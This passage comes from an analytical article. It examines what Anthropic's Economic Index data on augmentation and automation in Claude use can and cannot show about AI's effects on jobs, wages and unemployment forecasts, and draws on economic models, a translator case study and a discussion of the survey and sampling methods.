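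One of the model's inputs is the share of AI use that automates work rather than augmenting it. The modest scenario assumes 50%, which is close to the Economic Index figure for Claude.ai, and the substantial scenario assumes 75%, which matches the figure for API traffic. The extreme scenario assumes 90%, with people mostly handing work to AI agents.

As AI reduces the need for cognitive workers, the model moves them into other occupations. It gives the growth of those other occupations as approximately

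(1 − ρ)ψ*md* + (1 − σ)(1 − ψ)*mda*

*md* is the share of all work done with AI, ψ is the automated share of that work, ρ is the number of new human tasks per automated task, and *a* is the productivity gain, expressed as a logarithm. The first term is the work that passes from people to machines. The second is the labor saved when AI helps people work faster. How much of that saving displaces workers depends on σ, which measures how strongly demand responds when a task becomes cheaper. Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5, so extra demand absorbs half of the labor saved and the other half has to move to other work.

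In the substantial scenario, the first term is 6.8% and the second is 0.7%. If all AI use were augmentation, the first term would disappear and the second would rise to 2.7%. Augmentation alone would therefore still push some people out of cognitive work, though far fewer.

That result would reverse if σ were above 1, as some estimates suggest, because demand would then grow enough for augmentation to create cognitive jobs. Amodei had this effect in mind when he invoked the Jevons paradox, so his hopeful remark in May depends on demand responding more strongly than his own economists assume.

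Unemployment in the model comes from two kinds of delay. Employers are slow to cut the wages of cognitive workers, so they lay some of them off. Those workers then have trouble finding jobs outside their field. In the modest scenario, looking for work in the other group is 17% as effective as looking within their own, and this falls to 8% and 4% in the other two scenarios.

Overall unemployment stays within its historical range in the modest and substantial scenarios. In the substantial scenario, however, cognitive workers' pay stagnates and their unemployment rate rises by more than half, while other workers' wages grow. In the extreme scenario, overall unemployment reaches 11.9%, higher than the annual peak of just under 10% after the 2008 financial crisis. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a summary for general readers, explains that this scenario would probably require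 self-improving AI and rapid adoption.

Amodei's range of 10–20% therefore overlaps only with the extreme scenario. In the substantial one, the economy grows by 5.4% a year in 2030, but unemployment is less than half his lower figure. This is a bigger challenge to his forecast than the 52% figure, because it concerns the same outcome over almost the same period. But it doesn't refute him, because Korinek and colleagues wrote that none of the three scenarios could yet be ruled out.

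The model cannot test Amodei's claim about entry-level jobs, because it does not distinguish workers by age or experience. One part of his forecast could easily come true without the other. If entry-level positions made up 8% of cognitive jobs, losing half of them would account for the entire 3.9% fall in the substantial scenario, and unemployment would still be close to normal. Such losses alone could raise unemployment from 3.8% to 20% only if more than half of all cognitive jobs were entry-level.

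Other simplifications could make the model too optimistic or too pessimistic. It leaves out any government response and the fall in spending when people lose their jobs, which could cause further job losses. Anthropic reported that some outside economists who read a draft doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. Some saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already showed.

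Workers could lose out even if AI is not extraordinary. In one variant, Korinek and colleagues kept the substantial scenario's assumptions about capability, adoption and productivity but used the extreme scenario's assumptions about automation, new tasks and job searches. They also assumed that investment would respond slowly. GDP was 7.2% higher than without AI, but total labor income fell by an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP.

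### How to judge the forecast before 2030

In this model, almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so stable employment figures in 2026 are compatible with all three. Korinek said in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the next year or two would show how quickly AI's capabilities, adoption and productivity gains were growing, though other economic shocks could obscure the early signals.

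The earliest deadline comes from Amodei, who expected companies to move toward automation within about two years, or by mid-2027. That prediction will have failed if companies are using AI as collaboratively then as they were in 2025. A move to automation would make him right about how companies use AI, but not necessarily about jobs.

For entry-level jobs, researchers would first have to choose a baseline, such as the number of people in their early twenties working in highly exposed office occupations in May 2025. If that number fell steadily to half over five years, it would drop by about 13% a year and be down by about a third by May 2028. If it had barely fallen by then, compared with older workers and less exposed occupations, it would have to halve in only two years for the forecast to come true. That would be possible, but much less likely.

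If unemployment has not reached 10% by May 2030, that part of Amodei's forecast was wrong. In its June 2026 Economic Policy Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed using the unemployment rate as the main trigger for government action, with stronger measures at about 5%, at about 10% and above historical peaks. The 10% level matches the bottom of Amodei's range.

Unemployment of 10% would not be enough to prove Amodei right, because an ordinary recession could also cause it. Output falls along with employment in a recession, but in both Amodei's scenario and the extreme one, the economy grows very quickly while people lose their jobs, and cognitive workers are affected most. To support his June warning of enduring losses, unemployment would also have to stay high instead of falling after a few years.

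Low unemployment could also hide serious harm. When Korinek and colleagues let wages adjust immediately in the extreme scenario, only 2.6% of cognitive workers were unemployed, but their wages were 42% lower than they would have been without AI. Such a labor market could contain the poorly paid underclass that Amodei described in January 2026, even though his unemployment forecast would be wrong. Because unemployment figures can miss this harm, Anthropic recommends also tracking wages, underemployment, labor force participation and workers' share of national income.

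## Why collaborative use does not show that jobs are safe

The Economic Index does not measure employment, and usage data alone can neither show that AI is displacing workers nor rule it out. The way someone uses Claude does not determine how many people an employer needs. A company can cut staff because its remaining employees get so much done with AI, and a person can hand Claude a whole task that no one would have paid a human to do. Readers who took the January report as good news therefore could not safely assume that people who work with Claude keep their jobs, and readers alarmed by the September report could not safely assume that people who delegate to Claude put someone out of work.

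### Two meanings of "augmentation"

In the Index, augmentation is a label for a conversation. What happens to anyone's job afterward plays no part in it.

Economists use "augmentation" to describe a kind of technology. In *New Frontiers* (2024), Autor, Chin and colleagues studied how inventions changed US occupations between 1940 and 2018. They defined augmentation innovations as technologies that improve or extend what an occupation produces, which can create demand for new expertise. They defined automation innovations as technologies that substitute for the labor used to produce it.

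To tell augmentation from automation, they compared the text of US patents with descriptions of each occupation. A patent counted as augmentation if it resembled the occupation's products or services, as automation if it resembled the workers' tasks, and as both if it resembled both. For example, a 1999 patent on strengthening fingernails counted as augmentation for the occupation that includes nail technicians, and a 1976 patent on automatic mail processing counted as automation for mail handlers.

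Autor and colleagues then found that employment and total wages grew in occupations exposed to augmentation and shrank in those exposed to automation. Because inventors might be drawn to growing occupations, the researchers also isolated the part of innovation that stemmed from breakthroughs two decades earlier, and they found the same pattern. The claim that augmentation raises demand for labor therefore rests on a definition about products and on decades of employment records, and that evidence does not extend to Anthropic's category of the same name.

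Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) use a related term, "labor-augmenting," in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* for tools that make workers better at tasks they already do, such as an electric cable stripper for electricians. They warn that such tools are "not guaranteed to boost labor demand or earnings," because higher output can push down the price of the work. Of the five types of technology they describe, only the one that creates new tasks is unambiguously good for workers. Most of November's rise in augmentation came from revising drafts with Claude, which usually looks more like using the cable stripper than doing a new task.

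Acemoglu and colleagues also imagine two AI tools for aircraft mechanics. One uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to guide uncertified people through repairs. The other helps trained mechanics diagnose difficult faults from photographs, data and notes. Both involve steady exchange with the user, so a classifier might well label transcripts from both as augmentation. But the first would lower mechanics' pay even if airlines hired more of them, because their skill would no longer be scarce. The second would let mechanics do harder work, though experienced ones might face more competition from beginners.

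Either style of use can thus go with either result for workers, as these invented cases illustrate:

| | Employer needs fewer people | Employer needs as many people, or more |
|---|---|---|
| **Collaborative use** | Six copywriters revise drafts with Claude and produce what ten used to. Four leave, and the agency does not replace them. | Mechanics work through difficult faults with Claude, and the airline hires more of them to keep older planes flying. |
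| **Delegated use** | A company has Claude copy figures from invoices and stops hiring data entry clerks. | A café owner has Claude translate a menu that she would never have paid a translator to do. |

### Why the result depends on demand

In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), the economist James Bessen uses a simple model to explain how the same gain in productivity can create jobs in one industry and destroy them in another. He assumes that labor is the only cost and that competition keeps prices in line with costs. If a worker earns *w* and produces *A* units, each unit costs *w*/*A*. The industry employs enough workers to make what customers buy at that price.

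When productivity rises by *g*, each unit takes about *g* less labor, which reduces the number of workers. But the price also falls by about *g*, and customers buy more. If *e* is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%, sales grow by about *e* × *g*. With wages unchanged, the demand for labor therefore changes by about

(*e* − 1) × *g*

A gain of 20% is realistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, puts the usual gain at 15–30% in experiments in real workplaces. Suppose 100 people write market reports, and AI lets each of them write 20% more. If *e* is 0.5, the firms that employ them need about 10% fewer people. If *e* is 1.5, they need about 10% more. (The formula is exact only for small changes. The full calculation gives a fall of 8.7% and a rise of 9.5%.)

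The formula has no term for how people converse with Claude. If all 100 people worked back and forth with Claude, every conversation would count as augmentation, but ten of them could still lose their jobs. Korinek and colleagues assumed the lower value, 0.5, in their 2030 scenarios, which is why augmentation pushed some people out of office work even without automation.

Workers fare worse if prices do not fall. An employer that keeps the savings as profit sells no more reports than before and needs about 17% fewer people to write them.

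Rising productivity can also add jobs in an industry at one stage and cut them at a later one. Output per hour in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but people bought a hundred times as much cotton cloth, so employment grew. Cloth had been expensive, and many people wanted more than they could afford. Once they had enough, further price cuts added few sales. The number of production workers in the main branch of textile weaving fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. Foreign trade explains some of that loss, but Bessen attributes most of the decline in manufacturing jobs since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

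To predict the effect of AI on copywriters, an economist would therefore need to know how much more copy clients would buy at a lower price. Chat transcripts would not help with that, though clients' budgets and sales records might.

The formula leaves out some ways people can lose jobs. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that making workers more efficient can reduce employment when firms cannot easily expand output. For instance, a clinic whose doctors finish their notes sooner may have no free rooms to see more patients, so it may need fewer doctors.

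Bessen's model also assumes that people still do the work, only faster. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labor market in which AI can fill whole positions. With *e* at 1.5, a value at which Bessen's formula predicts more jobs, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points. Reduced hiring accounted for about 60% of the lost jobs and layoffs for the rest. With *e* at 4 or 8, unemployment rose by less than one point, because companies grew enough to employ both people and AI.

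In the simulation, AI ended up doing about a third of the work whether many people lost their jobs or hardly any did. These numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions and are not a forecast. But they suggest that even a perfect count of the work AI does, across every company and product, would not be enough to calculate displacement.

### What the usage data omit

Anthropic's data lack most of what a researcher would need for that calculation:

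- The employer. The published data do not connect conversations to companies, so no one can compare firms that use Claude heavily with similar firms that don't.
- Headcount. The data do not include the number of people doing a job before and after Claude arrived.
- Wages. A worker can keep a job and earn less for it.
- The counterfactual, or what would have happened without Claude. An employee might have done the task, the company might have hired someone, or the task might never have been done.
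- People who lost their jobs. They stop having conversations about that work, while the colleagues who kept theirs continue.
- Work done with other AI products. A company that replaces staff with a competitor's system leaves no trace in Claude's records.

The January report assesses whether users could have done the task themselves, which is the closest it comes to showing what they would have done without AI. But being able to do a task doesn't mean they would have done it. A shop owner who can write a press release might still have paid an agency to write it.

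Some of these gaps can make the chat data look more reassuring as displacement gets worse. In the copywriting example, the four people who left no longer appear in the work conversations, and the six who stayed appear as collaborators. If one of the four revised a résumé with Claude, that conversation would probably count as augmentation and raise the share that the press reported as good news.

Work can also leave the chat service when companies automate it. Anthropic expects that tasks found suitable for automation "may graduate from interactive chat to API deployment." Suppose Claude.ai has 100 conversations, half of them augmentation and half automation, and businesses move 20 of the automated ones to the API. Augmentation's share rises from 50% to 62.5% (50 of the remaining 80), although nobody is using Claude more collaboratively.

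Alarming readings of the API data have the same weakness. A company's software can send Claude thousands of requests to sort customer comments that no employee had read. Each request would count as automation even though it replaced no one's work. The records would look the same if the company had previously paid three people to sort the comments.

In the January report, Anthropic estimated how much of each occupation's working day Claude could handle successfully, but wrote that the implications "depend on how often these Claude conversations actually displace or augment work" that people would otherwise do. It thought AI probably does replace work that data entry clerks used to do by hand. It found it less clear that teachers spend any less time lecturing when Claude helps with part of a lecture.

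In that passage, Anthropic uses "augment" in roughly the economists' sense. It had already sorted a million Claude.ai conversations into automation and augmentation, and it could have cited those labels if they had settled the question. Instead, it left the question open and suggested that future research could use API data to find out which tasks businesses are building into their regular operations.

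### What the labels can still indicate

The demand formula suggests one reason to still pay attention to the labels. Extra sales create more work for people if a person has to take part in producing every unit, but mostly create more work for AI if it does the whole task. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a robot that installs electrical cables. Even if lower prices made demand for cabling soar, builders would not need electricians to install it.

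A high share of delegated conversations in an occupation could therefore be an early sign that demand will not protect its workers. Economists have taken this possibility seriously. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, for example, used the distinction between delegated and collaborative use to compare changes in employment across occupations in US payroll records. Anthropic also reasoned that white-collar workers might be more exposed if automation were more common in tasks that take more schooling, but it found automation about equally common at all levels of schooling.

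Another test compares Anthropic's labels with a measure that does not depend on Claude. In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) used a Google model to assess 18,797 O\*NET tasks in each of 124 countries. They first used it to identify tasks where current technology could take over a meaningful part of the work at a cost typical employers would accept. They then used it to classify those tasks by whether the technology would mainly replace labor, would mainly assist workers, or could plausibly do either.

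Garg and colleagues compared these judgments with Anthropic's data for April and May 2026. Claude users tended to automate more in the broad types of work that the Google model rated as replaceable. The estimated association was 21.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 10.7, which gives a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to about 42 points. The estimate became imprecise when they gave more weight to activities that made up more of Claude's use. They called the result "secondary evidence".

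This modestly supports the view that Anthropic's labels reflect something about the work as well as the style of the chat. But both measures come from AI models, which could make similar mistakes, and neither records what happened to any job. Garg and colleagues stress that the Atlas measures what is feasible, not actual changes in employment or wages. Even its augmentation category covers only cases in which technology reduces the human labor a task requires.

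The Atlas also gives a reason not to rely too heavily on task labels. The model classified roughly 45–55% of the tasks that technology could affect as ones where employers could plausibly use it either to replace workers or to support them. For about half of the affected work, then, the result depends largely on how companies organize it.

The labels are probably most useful for deciding which occupations to study first. A sharp rise in delegation in one occupation is a reason to examine its job openings and pay before those of others. Researchers still have to check occupations without such a rise, because employers can need fewer people even when the remaining workers use Claude the same way as before.

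### The example of translators

Translation is a good test because machines have done part of the work for years, and there is outside evidence on what happened to translators. *New Anthropic Economic Index Translation Data 2026* (2026), by the language-industry publication Slator, examined the January data on translators' and interpreters' tasks. These made up only 0.71% of Claude use, up from 0.63% in the September edition. Slator said this use centered on review, validation and support, and concluded that Claude's strongest role was not in replacing translators.

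Its own figures on translation are more mixed. Proofreading and revising translations were mostly augmentation, and the share of these conversations in which users asked Claude to check their work rose from 11% to 17%. Users and Claude refined something together in 65% of conversations about checking the original text or consulting its author. But translating the text itself, which is the core of the job, was mostly automation, and users typically gave a single instruction with little discussion.

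Interpreting went from entirely directive in the September edition to 52% directive in the January edition. A change that large may mean that the sample contained few interpreting conversations. Slator also did not report how many conversations each task accounted for, so readers cannot tell from its article whether checking was more common than translating. Since Anthropic matches conversations to tasks, not to people's jobs, many of the users may have been tourists or students.

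Slator found Claude's low autonomy reassuring because people still set the goals and take responsibility for the meaning. But the person in control may be the client rather than a translator. Someone who asks Claude to translate a paragraph into French leaves it few decisions to make, but still gets the translation without using a translator.

VoxEU's *Lost in translation* (2025) compared local labor markets in the US after Google Translate became available as a mobile app. The number of translators declined in areas where more people adopted it. This comparison between areas is better evidence of an effect than a national decline alone would be. The study also found that better machine translation reduced demand for foreign language skills in general. Acemoglu and colleagues report that employment of professional translators in the US has declined modestly and is likely to fall further.

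Pay has fallen too. According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, many subtitling agencies now pay freelancers to check and correct machine translations rather than to translate from scratch. The agencies expect this work to go much faster, so they have cut their rates.

AI Directory, a website that summarized the newspaper's reporting, adds that translators' share of US employment has fallen by almost 20% from its peak and that their typical wage is now below the average for the whole economy. One translator of legal and academic texts said that rates per word had dropped by about half. At half the rate, a translator has to translate twice as many words an hour to earn the same, and one who translates only 50% more earns a quarter less.

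If one of these freelancers pasted machine-generated subtitles into Claude and asked whether they were accurate, Anthropic's classifier would probably label the conversation as augmentation. The label would be correct, since the translator is checking work with Claude's help. But it would not show that the translator used to write the subtitles and earned more for doing so, or that the agency's own system, which Claude's data doesn't cover, produced the first version.

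Claude did not cause most of the decline in translators' pay and jobs. Growth in the number of translators slowed around 2010, long before Claude existed, and the VoxEU study is about Google Translate. The example shows that collaborative work can accompany falling pay and fewer jobs, but not that it causes them. It also gives some support to people who defend the labels, because users mostly delegated the occupation's central tasks, a warning sign that would not have been visible from proofreading alone.

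## Whose usage the 52% figure describes, and how it has changed

If Anthropic's labels are useful mainly as an early warning, it matters whose conversations they describe. The 52% figure covers only individuals' chats from one week of November 2025, and more of Claude's work has since moved to agents.

### Two channels with no meaningful average

Automation was 45% on Claude.ai and about 75% in API traffic, so a simple average of the two samples is about 60%. But Anthropic sampled a million records from each channel regardless of its traffic. The weighted figure would be 72% if the API handled ten records for every Claude.ai conversation, and about 53% if Claude.ai handled three conversations for every API record. Automation exceeds half of the total if API records make up more than a sixth of it.

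Knowing the real traffic would not fully solve the problem, because Claude.ai and the API count usage in different units. A chat with 13 exchanges counts as one record on Claude.ai but as 13 through the API. A weighted average would therefore depend heavily on how many API requests each piece of software splits its work into.

The way Anthropic samples API traffic can also exaggerate delegation. Suppose a programmer spends an afternoon with Claude in a coding tool, rejecting some suggestions and revising others. The API sample might include only one exchange from the middle, such as a request to rename a variable, which looks directive on its own. If the same session took place on Claude.ai, the classifier would process all of it and probably label it task iteration.

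In September 2025, Appel and colleagues found that automation was the more common pattern in 97% of tasks in API traffic, compared with 47% of those on Claude.ai. The API result could be this uniform because software usually hands Claude a complete task, but a bias in the records would also produce it.

The kinds of work in the API records provide more independent evidence. Anthropic found that office and administrative tasks, including sorting email and scheduling meetings, rose by three percentage points to 13% of these records between August and November. A company that builds software for these tasks probably doesn't want an employee to discuss each one with Claude. The gap between the channels is therefore probably real, though smaller than 30 points.

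Both samples also leave out some business use. The Claude.ai sample excludes the Team and Enterprise plans that companies buy for their staff. The API sample excludes customers who reach Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services, which PPC Land, a trade site about online marketing, distinguished from Anthropic's own API. The 52% figure does not include employees who chat with Claude on a company plan, whose habits are among the most relevant to the claim that AI helps workers.

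Most of the people the 52% figure covers are outside the US. Americans accounted for 21.6% of Claude.ai use in August 2025. Appel and colleagues found that people in countries with more use per person delegated less, even after adjusting for differences in tasks. The US figure could therefore differ from 52%, although most of the evidence on AI and employment comes from the US.

### The split from early 2025 to early 2026

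| Data collected | Claude.ai: augmentation | Claude.ai: automation | Claude.ai: directive use | API: automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024–January 2025 | 55–57% | 41–43% | 27% | No data |
| February–March 2025 | 55% | 42% | – | No data |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% | About 75% |
| February 2026 | 53% | About 44% | – | "Decreased sharply" |

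The figures for the first edition vary mainly because Anthropic later counted conversations that fit neither category. Deep Ganguli, the leader of Anthropic's societal impacts team, told Axios at the time that the team had kept only conversations about work for that edition. The November 2025 sample also included coursework and personal use, so the 57% and 52% figures describe different groups of conversations.

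By August 2025, directive use had risen from 27% to 39%, and automation had overtaken augmentation for the first time. Appel and colleagues discussed two explanations for the shift, with different consequences for workers. If it happened because better models could take over more tasks, the people doing those tasks would be at greater risk of displacement. If it happened because users were learning how to delegate, workers who adapted well might be in greater demand and earn more.

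Changes in programming fit the first explanation. Requests to create new code more than doubled, from 4.1% to 8.6% of conversations, while debugging fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. Appel and colleagues suggested that Claude had become more reliable, so users spent less time fixing its work.

Part of the published seven-point rise in automation came from a change of classifier. With Sonnet 3.7 as the classifier, which Anthropic used for the March 2025 edition, automation rose three points, from 42% in that edition to 45% in August.

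### Why delegation fell in November

Directive use fell by seven points between August and November, but automation fell by only four. Feedback loops, the other type of automation, must have risen from about 10% to 13%. Some of the decline in directive use was therefore a shift to feedback loops, not to augmentation.

Anthropic suggested that new features had encouraged collaboration. Claude could now create files, remember information between conversations and use Skills, which are saved instructions for particular workflows. But these features could also have encouraged delegation, since users have less to explain when Claude remembers their preferences and less reason to work through a spreadsheet in the chat when Claude can produce a finished one. In the same report, Anthropic linked better models and new features to the rise in delegation before August. A better test would compare people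 who used the new features with similar people who didn't.

The change of classifier from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 is a more serious problem. In January, Anthropic reported no test of how this change affected the results, although it had tested the previous change. If Sonnet 4.5 classifies conversations the same way Sonnet 3.7 did, automation was 45% in both August and November, and there was no reversal. Automation could also have fallen more than the new classifier showed.

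A shift in the mix of tasks probably explains little of the change, because augmentation rose across a broad range of occupational groups. A shift in the mix of new and experienced users could not easily explain it either. According to PPC Land, directive use in February 2026 was 8.7 percentage points lower among people who had joined at least six months earlier. If the gap was the same in 2025, the share of experienced users would have had to rise by 80 percentage points to reduce directive use by seven points.

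Random error is negligible in samples of a million conversations, but a single week can still be unusual. The August sample came from August 4–11, when many students were on vacation, and the November sample came from term time. Students asking for explanations would raise the augmentation share, but most of the rise came from task iteration, so the school calendar explains it only if many students were also revising their work with Claude.

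Despite November's shift back toward collaboration, Anthropic wrote that "the underlying trend is still toward greater automation" and that the August data had overstated its speed. Its evidence was that automation remained higher than in early 2025, at 45% compared with 41%. A change of classifier could also produce a difference of that size, so the evidence for a slow rise is not much stronger than the evidence for November's reversal.

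### Coding moves out of the chat window

The fifth edition, *Learning curves*, came out in March 2026 and used data from February 5–12. Anthropic found that augmentation had increased slightly on Claude.ai, and PPC Land reported the new figure as 53%. This time the growth came from people seeking explanations or asking Claude to check their work, not from task iteration.

The users had changed as well. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on break, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. PPC Land reported that a Super Bowl advertising campaign had brought in many first-time users. Anthropic saw more simple questions about sports results and the weather. These have little to do with jobs, but they may count as learning, which would raise the augmentation share.

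At the same time, programming was moving to the API. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in API traffic. Much of this work came through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can read a project's files, change them and run the code. It splits a job into many small API calls, and Anthropic's classifier labels each call separately.

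Anthropic described this as a move from collaborative use in the chat to more automated work through the API. Yet the same report found that augmentation had risen slightly in *both* channels. This is possible if the work that moves is less collaborative than the average on Claude.ai but more collaborative than the average in the API. An invented example shows how:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
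| **Claude.ai** | 20 coding conversations, 8 of them augmentation; 80 others, 44 of them augmentation | The 80 others, 44 of them augmentation |
| Augmentation share | 52% | 55% |
| **API** | 100 records, 12 of them augmentation | The same 100 records plus 20 coding records, 6 of them augmentation |
| Augmentation share | 12% | 15% |
| **Coding alone** | 40% augmentation | 30% augmentation |

Coding becomes more automated in this example, but someone looking only at the two channel averages would conclude that people were collaborating more. Researchers would have to follow the same kind of work across both channels to avoid this mistake.

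Anthropic also reported that automation had "decreased sharply" in API traffic, a larger apparent shift toward collaboration than any on Claude.ai. The fall is weak evidence that businesses had begun to collaborate more. API augmentation rose only slightly, so many of the records must have ended up in neither category. A small step in the middle of a programming job may contain too little information to classify. PPC Land also attributed the fall to a change in how workflows were classified.

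Some clearly automated uses were growing. The share of API traffic for finding sales leads and writing to potential customers at least doubled between November and February, as did the share for monitoring markets and proposing trades. Anthropic wrote that tasks moving to the API might be a sign that the associated jobs will change sooner.

The best new evidence for the reassuring view was that people who had joined at least six months earlier delegated whole tasks less often than newer users, refined work with Claude more often and used it more for work. Anthropic acknowledged that this went against its suggestion from a year earlier that experienced users might delegate more. The finding also weakens the suggestion from September that delegation had increased because users were learning to delegate.

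But these were different people, not the same people observed over time. Early users may have been more skilled from the start, and people who found Claude unhelpful may have stopped using it. Anthropic controlled for differences in tasks, countries and models when it compared success rates, but the delegation figures are simple averages.

### A new method in June 2026

For the sixth edition, published in June 2026, Anthropic began sampling every day and combined ordinary chats with sessions in the Cowork agent. The main text gives no overall split between augmentation and automation. Even if it did, a change since February could come from adding Cowork, whose users may delegate more than people in ordinary chats.

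The report compares how much decision-making people left to Claude in different products. On a scale from 1 to 5, autonomy was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same tasks, and the rest from differences in what they produced.

When the output was a blog post, the median chat or Cowork conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. The model used doesn't fully explain the gap in autonomy, which was still 0.26 points when Anthropic compared only sessions that used a Sonnet model. People who choose Claude Code may be more inclined to delegate, but the comparison is good evidence that the split depends on the product as well as the task.

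Another result suggests that people remain involved in valuable work. Anthropic divided work conversations into three groups by the typical wage for the matching occupation. Conversations in the highest-paid group had 1.53 times as many turns as those in the lowest-paid group, and Claude also wrote more in each turn. Anthropic thought this looked more like augmenting labor than displacing it, provided that people stay involved in the most valuable tasks. But the conversations may be longer simply because the tasks are bigger.

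Human involvement also becomes harder to measure when agents do much of the work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their work week to read everything their agents produced. An employee can therefore be responsible for a task and exchange several messages about it without checking most of the result.

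### What Claude users expect

The June edition also included the first results of the Economic Index Survey, which Anthropic launched in April to learn what conversations do not reveal. Each month, Anthropic invites a new random sample of users whose accounts are at least two weeks old. For the June report, it linked the answers of about 9,700 people to a sample of up to 20 recent sessions per person.

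About 10% of respondents thought they were likely or very likely to lose their job within a year. Anthropic noted that this was slightly below the usual US rate of job loss but might still be high for people in stable office work. Of those who expected to lose their jobs, 38% gave AI as a reason. Respondents worried more about others, and over a third thought a junior colleague had a more than 60% chance of losing their job. Early-career respondents were the most worried about job loss.

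Anthropic found that people with a higher share of automated sessions were more optimistic about their pay, job security and chances of finding another job, and about the meaning, autonomy and human contact in their work. The pattern hardly changed when Anthropic accounted for how long they had used Claude. This suggests that delegation is not a direct sign of danger to the person delegating, since heavy delegators should then be the most pessimistic.

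This doesn't mean automation is safe for workers in general. Enthusiasts may delegate more and also expect better results, as Anthropic acknowledged. The person who delegates may also gain while someone else loses, as in Furman's example of the research assistant. Respondents' fears for junior colleagues are consistent with this, but they are predictions rather than records of job losses.

The survey also reached a narrow group. Computer and mathematical workers made up about 30% of respondents but 4% of US employment, and managers made up 23% of respondents but 7% of employment. Women were 12% of the linked sample. Anthropic excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions during the period, so people who stopped using Claude after losing a job would be missing.

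### Which comparisons hold up

Anthropic had published no later edition by mid-November 2026, when its page for the Index still gave June 26 as the last update. The company has published other research on work since then, including *Working with AI* (2026), which is based on interviews at 58 companies, but these studies do not continue the series on augmentation and automation.

The January finding still held for Claude.ai in the next edition, with augmentation ahead of automation in February 2026, but it does not describe Claude use as a whole. API traffic was already mostly automated in November 2025, and the growth of Claude Code has made Claude.ai a poorer guide to how people use Claude for programming.

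The comparison between March and August 2025 is the most reliable part of the Claude.ai series, because Sonnet 3.7 classified both sets of conversations. Automation rose modestly over that period, from 42% to 45%. The later Claude.ai figures show that automation and augmentation stayed close together, but they aren't reliable enough to show that a change of a few points reflects a change in behavior.

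The API data from August and November 2025 are roughly comparable, and automation made up about three-quarters of traffic in both months. The February 2026 result is not comparable in the same way, because Claude Code had become a large part of the sample and broke its work into small pieces. Anthropic could make much of the series comparable by classifying old and new conversations with the same model and reporting chat, Cowork and Claude Code separately.

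## From tasks to jobs

Anthropic's January report found that in 49% of jobs, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks, up from 36% in the first edition. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) treats exposure to AI, adoption, the reassignment of tasks and changes in employment as separate stages. The 49% figure shows only that some people have tried Claude on some of the work, not that AI has reached half the labor market or begun to take over half of all jobs.

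### What the 49% figure counts

The figure is based on task coverage, the share of an occupation's O\*NET tasks that appear in Claude data. A task counts if Claude matched it to at least 15 conversations in a sample of a million, or about one in 67,000. The figure therefore measures recorded use rather than what AI can do, although Axios wrote that these jobs "can now use AI".

The figure can rise but not fall, because Anthropic pools all its editions. A task that passed the threshold in January 2025 still counts even if nobody has used Claude for it since.

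It can even rise by chance. Suppose people use Claude for a rare task at a constant rate that produces an average of 12 matching conversations per sample. The task has about a 23% chance of reaching 15 conversations in any one sample, but about a 64% chance of reaching 15 at least once in four samples of the same size.

We can learn little about workers from the figure. Suppose bookkeepers have eight tasks, and two of them, sending invoices and writing payment reminders, appear in Claude data.

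| | Conversations about the two tasks | Bookkeepers employed | Task coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few shop owners try Claude | 40 | 100,000 | 25% |
| Most bookkeepers use Claude every day | 40,000 | 100,000 | 25% |
| Employers use Claude and cut half the jobs | 40,000 | 50,000 | 25% |

Bookkeeping would count toward the 49% in all three cases, although no bookkeeper has used Claude in the first case and half of all bookkeepers have lost their jobs in the third. Task coverage measures how many kinds of work people have tried with Claude, not how many workers in an occupation use it or how many the occupation still employs.

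By February 2026, the range of tasks people used Claude for had almost stopped growing. In the March edition, Anthropic reported that nearly all the tasks in its new sample had appeared in earlier ones and that the 49% figure had barely changed. Adoption could still have been growing, because the figure would stay the same if everyone used Claude ten times as much for the same tasks.

A figure for a whole occupation also may not apply to every worker in it. Respondents to the June 2026 survey said AI could do a larger share of their work than Anthropic's usage data suggested for their occupations. One explanation Anthropic gave is that not everyone does every task in their occupation. A bookkeeper who spends all week on invoices and reminders does only covered work, though the occupation's coverage is just 25%.

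In a March 2026 study of the labor market, Anthropic introduced a stricter measure called observed exposure. A task counts only if AI could in theory speed it up and it appears often enough in work-related use. Automated use and API traffic raise an occupation's score. This measure would exclude the shop owners' 40 conversations if they were too few to count as significant use. But it couldn't distinguish the bookkeepers who kept their jobs from those who lost them.

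### Weighting tasks by time and success

Task coverage treats a task that fills half the week the same as one that takes ten minutes. To correct for this, Appel and colleagues calculated effective AI coverage, the share of a worker's day that Claude can perform successfully:

effective AI coverage = Σ (share of working time × success rate)

The sum runs over all the tasks in the occupation, and uncovered tasks add nothing. Suppose a worker spends half the day on a task at which Claude succeeds 80% of the time, a fifth of the day on a task at which it succeeds 60% of the time, and the rest on uncovered tasks. Effective coverage is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52, or 52%. If those two are the only covered tasks of the job's ten, its task coverage is only 20%.

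Data entry workers, for example, have among the highest effective coverage of any occupation, although only two of their nine tasks appear in Claude data. This is because one of the two, reading source documents and entering the data, takes up most of their time and Claude does it well. Radiologists also rank higher on this measure, because interpreting images and writing reports take up most of their day.

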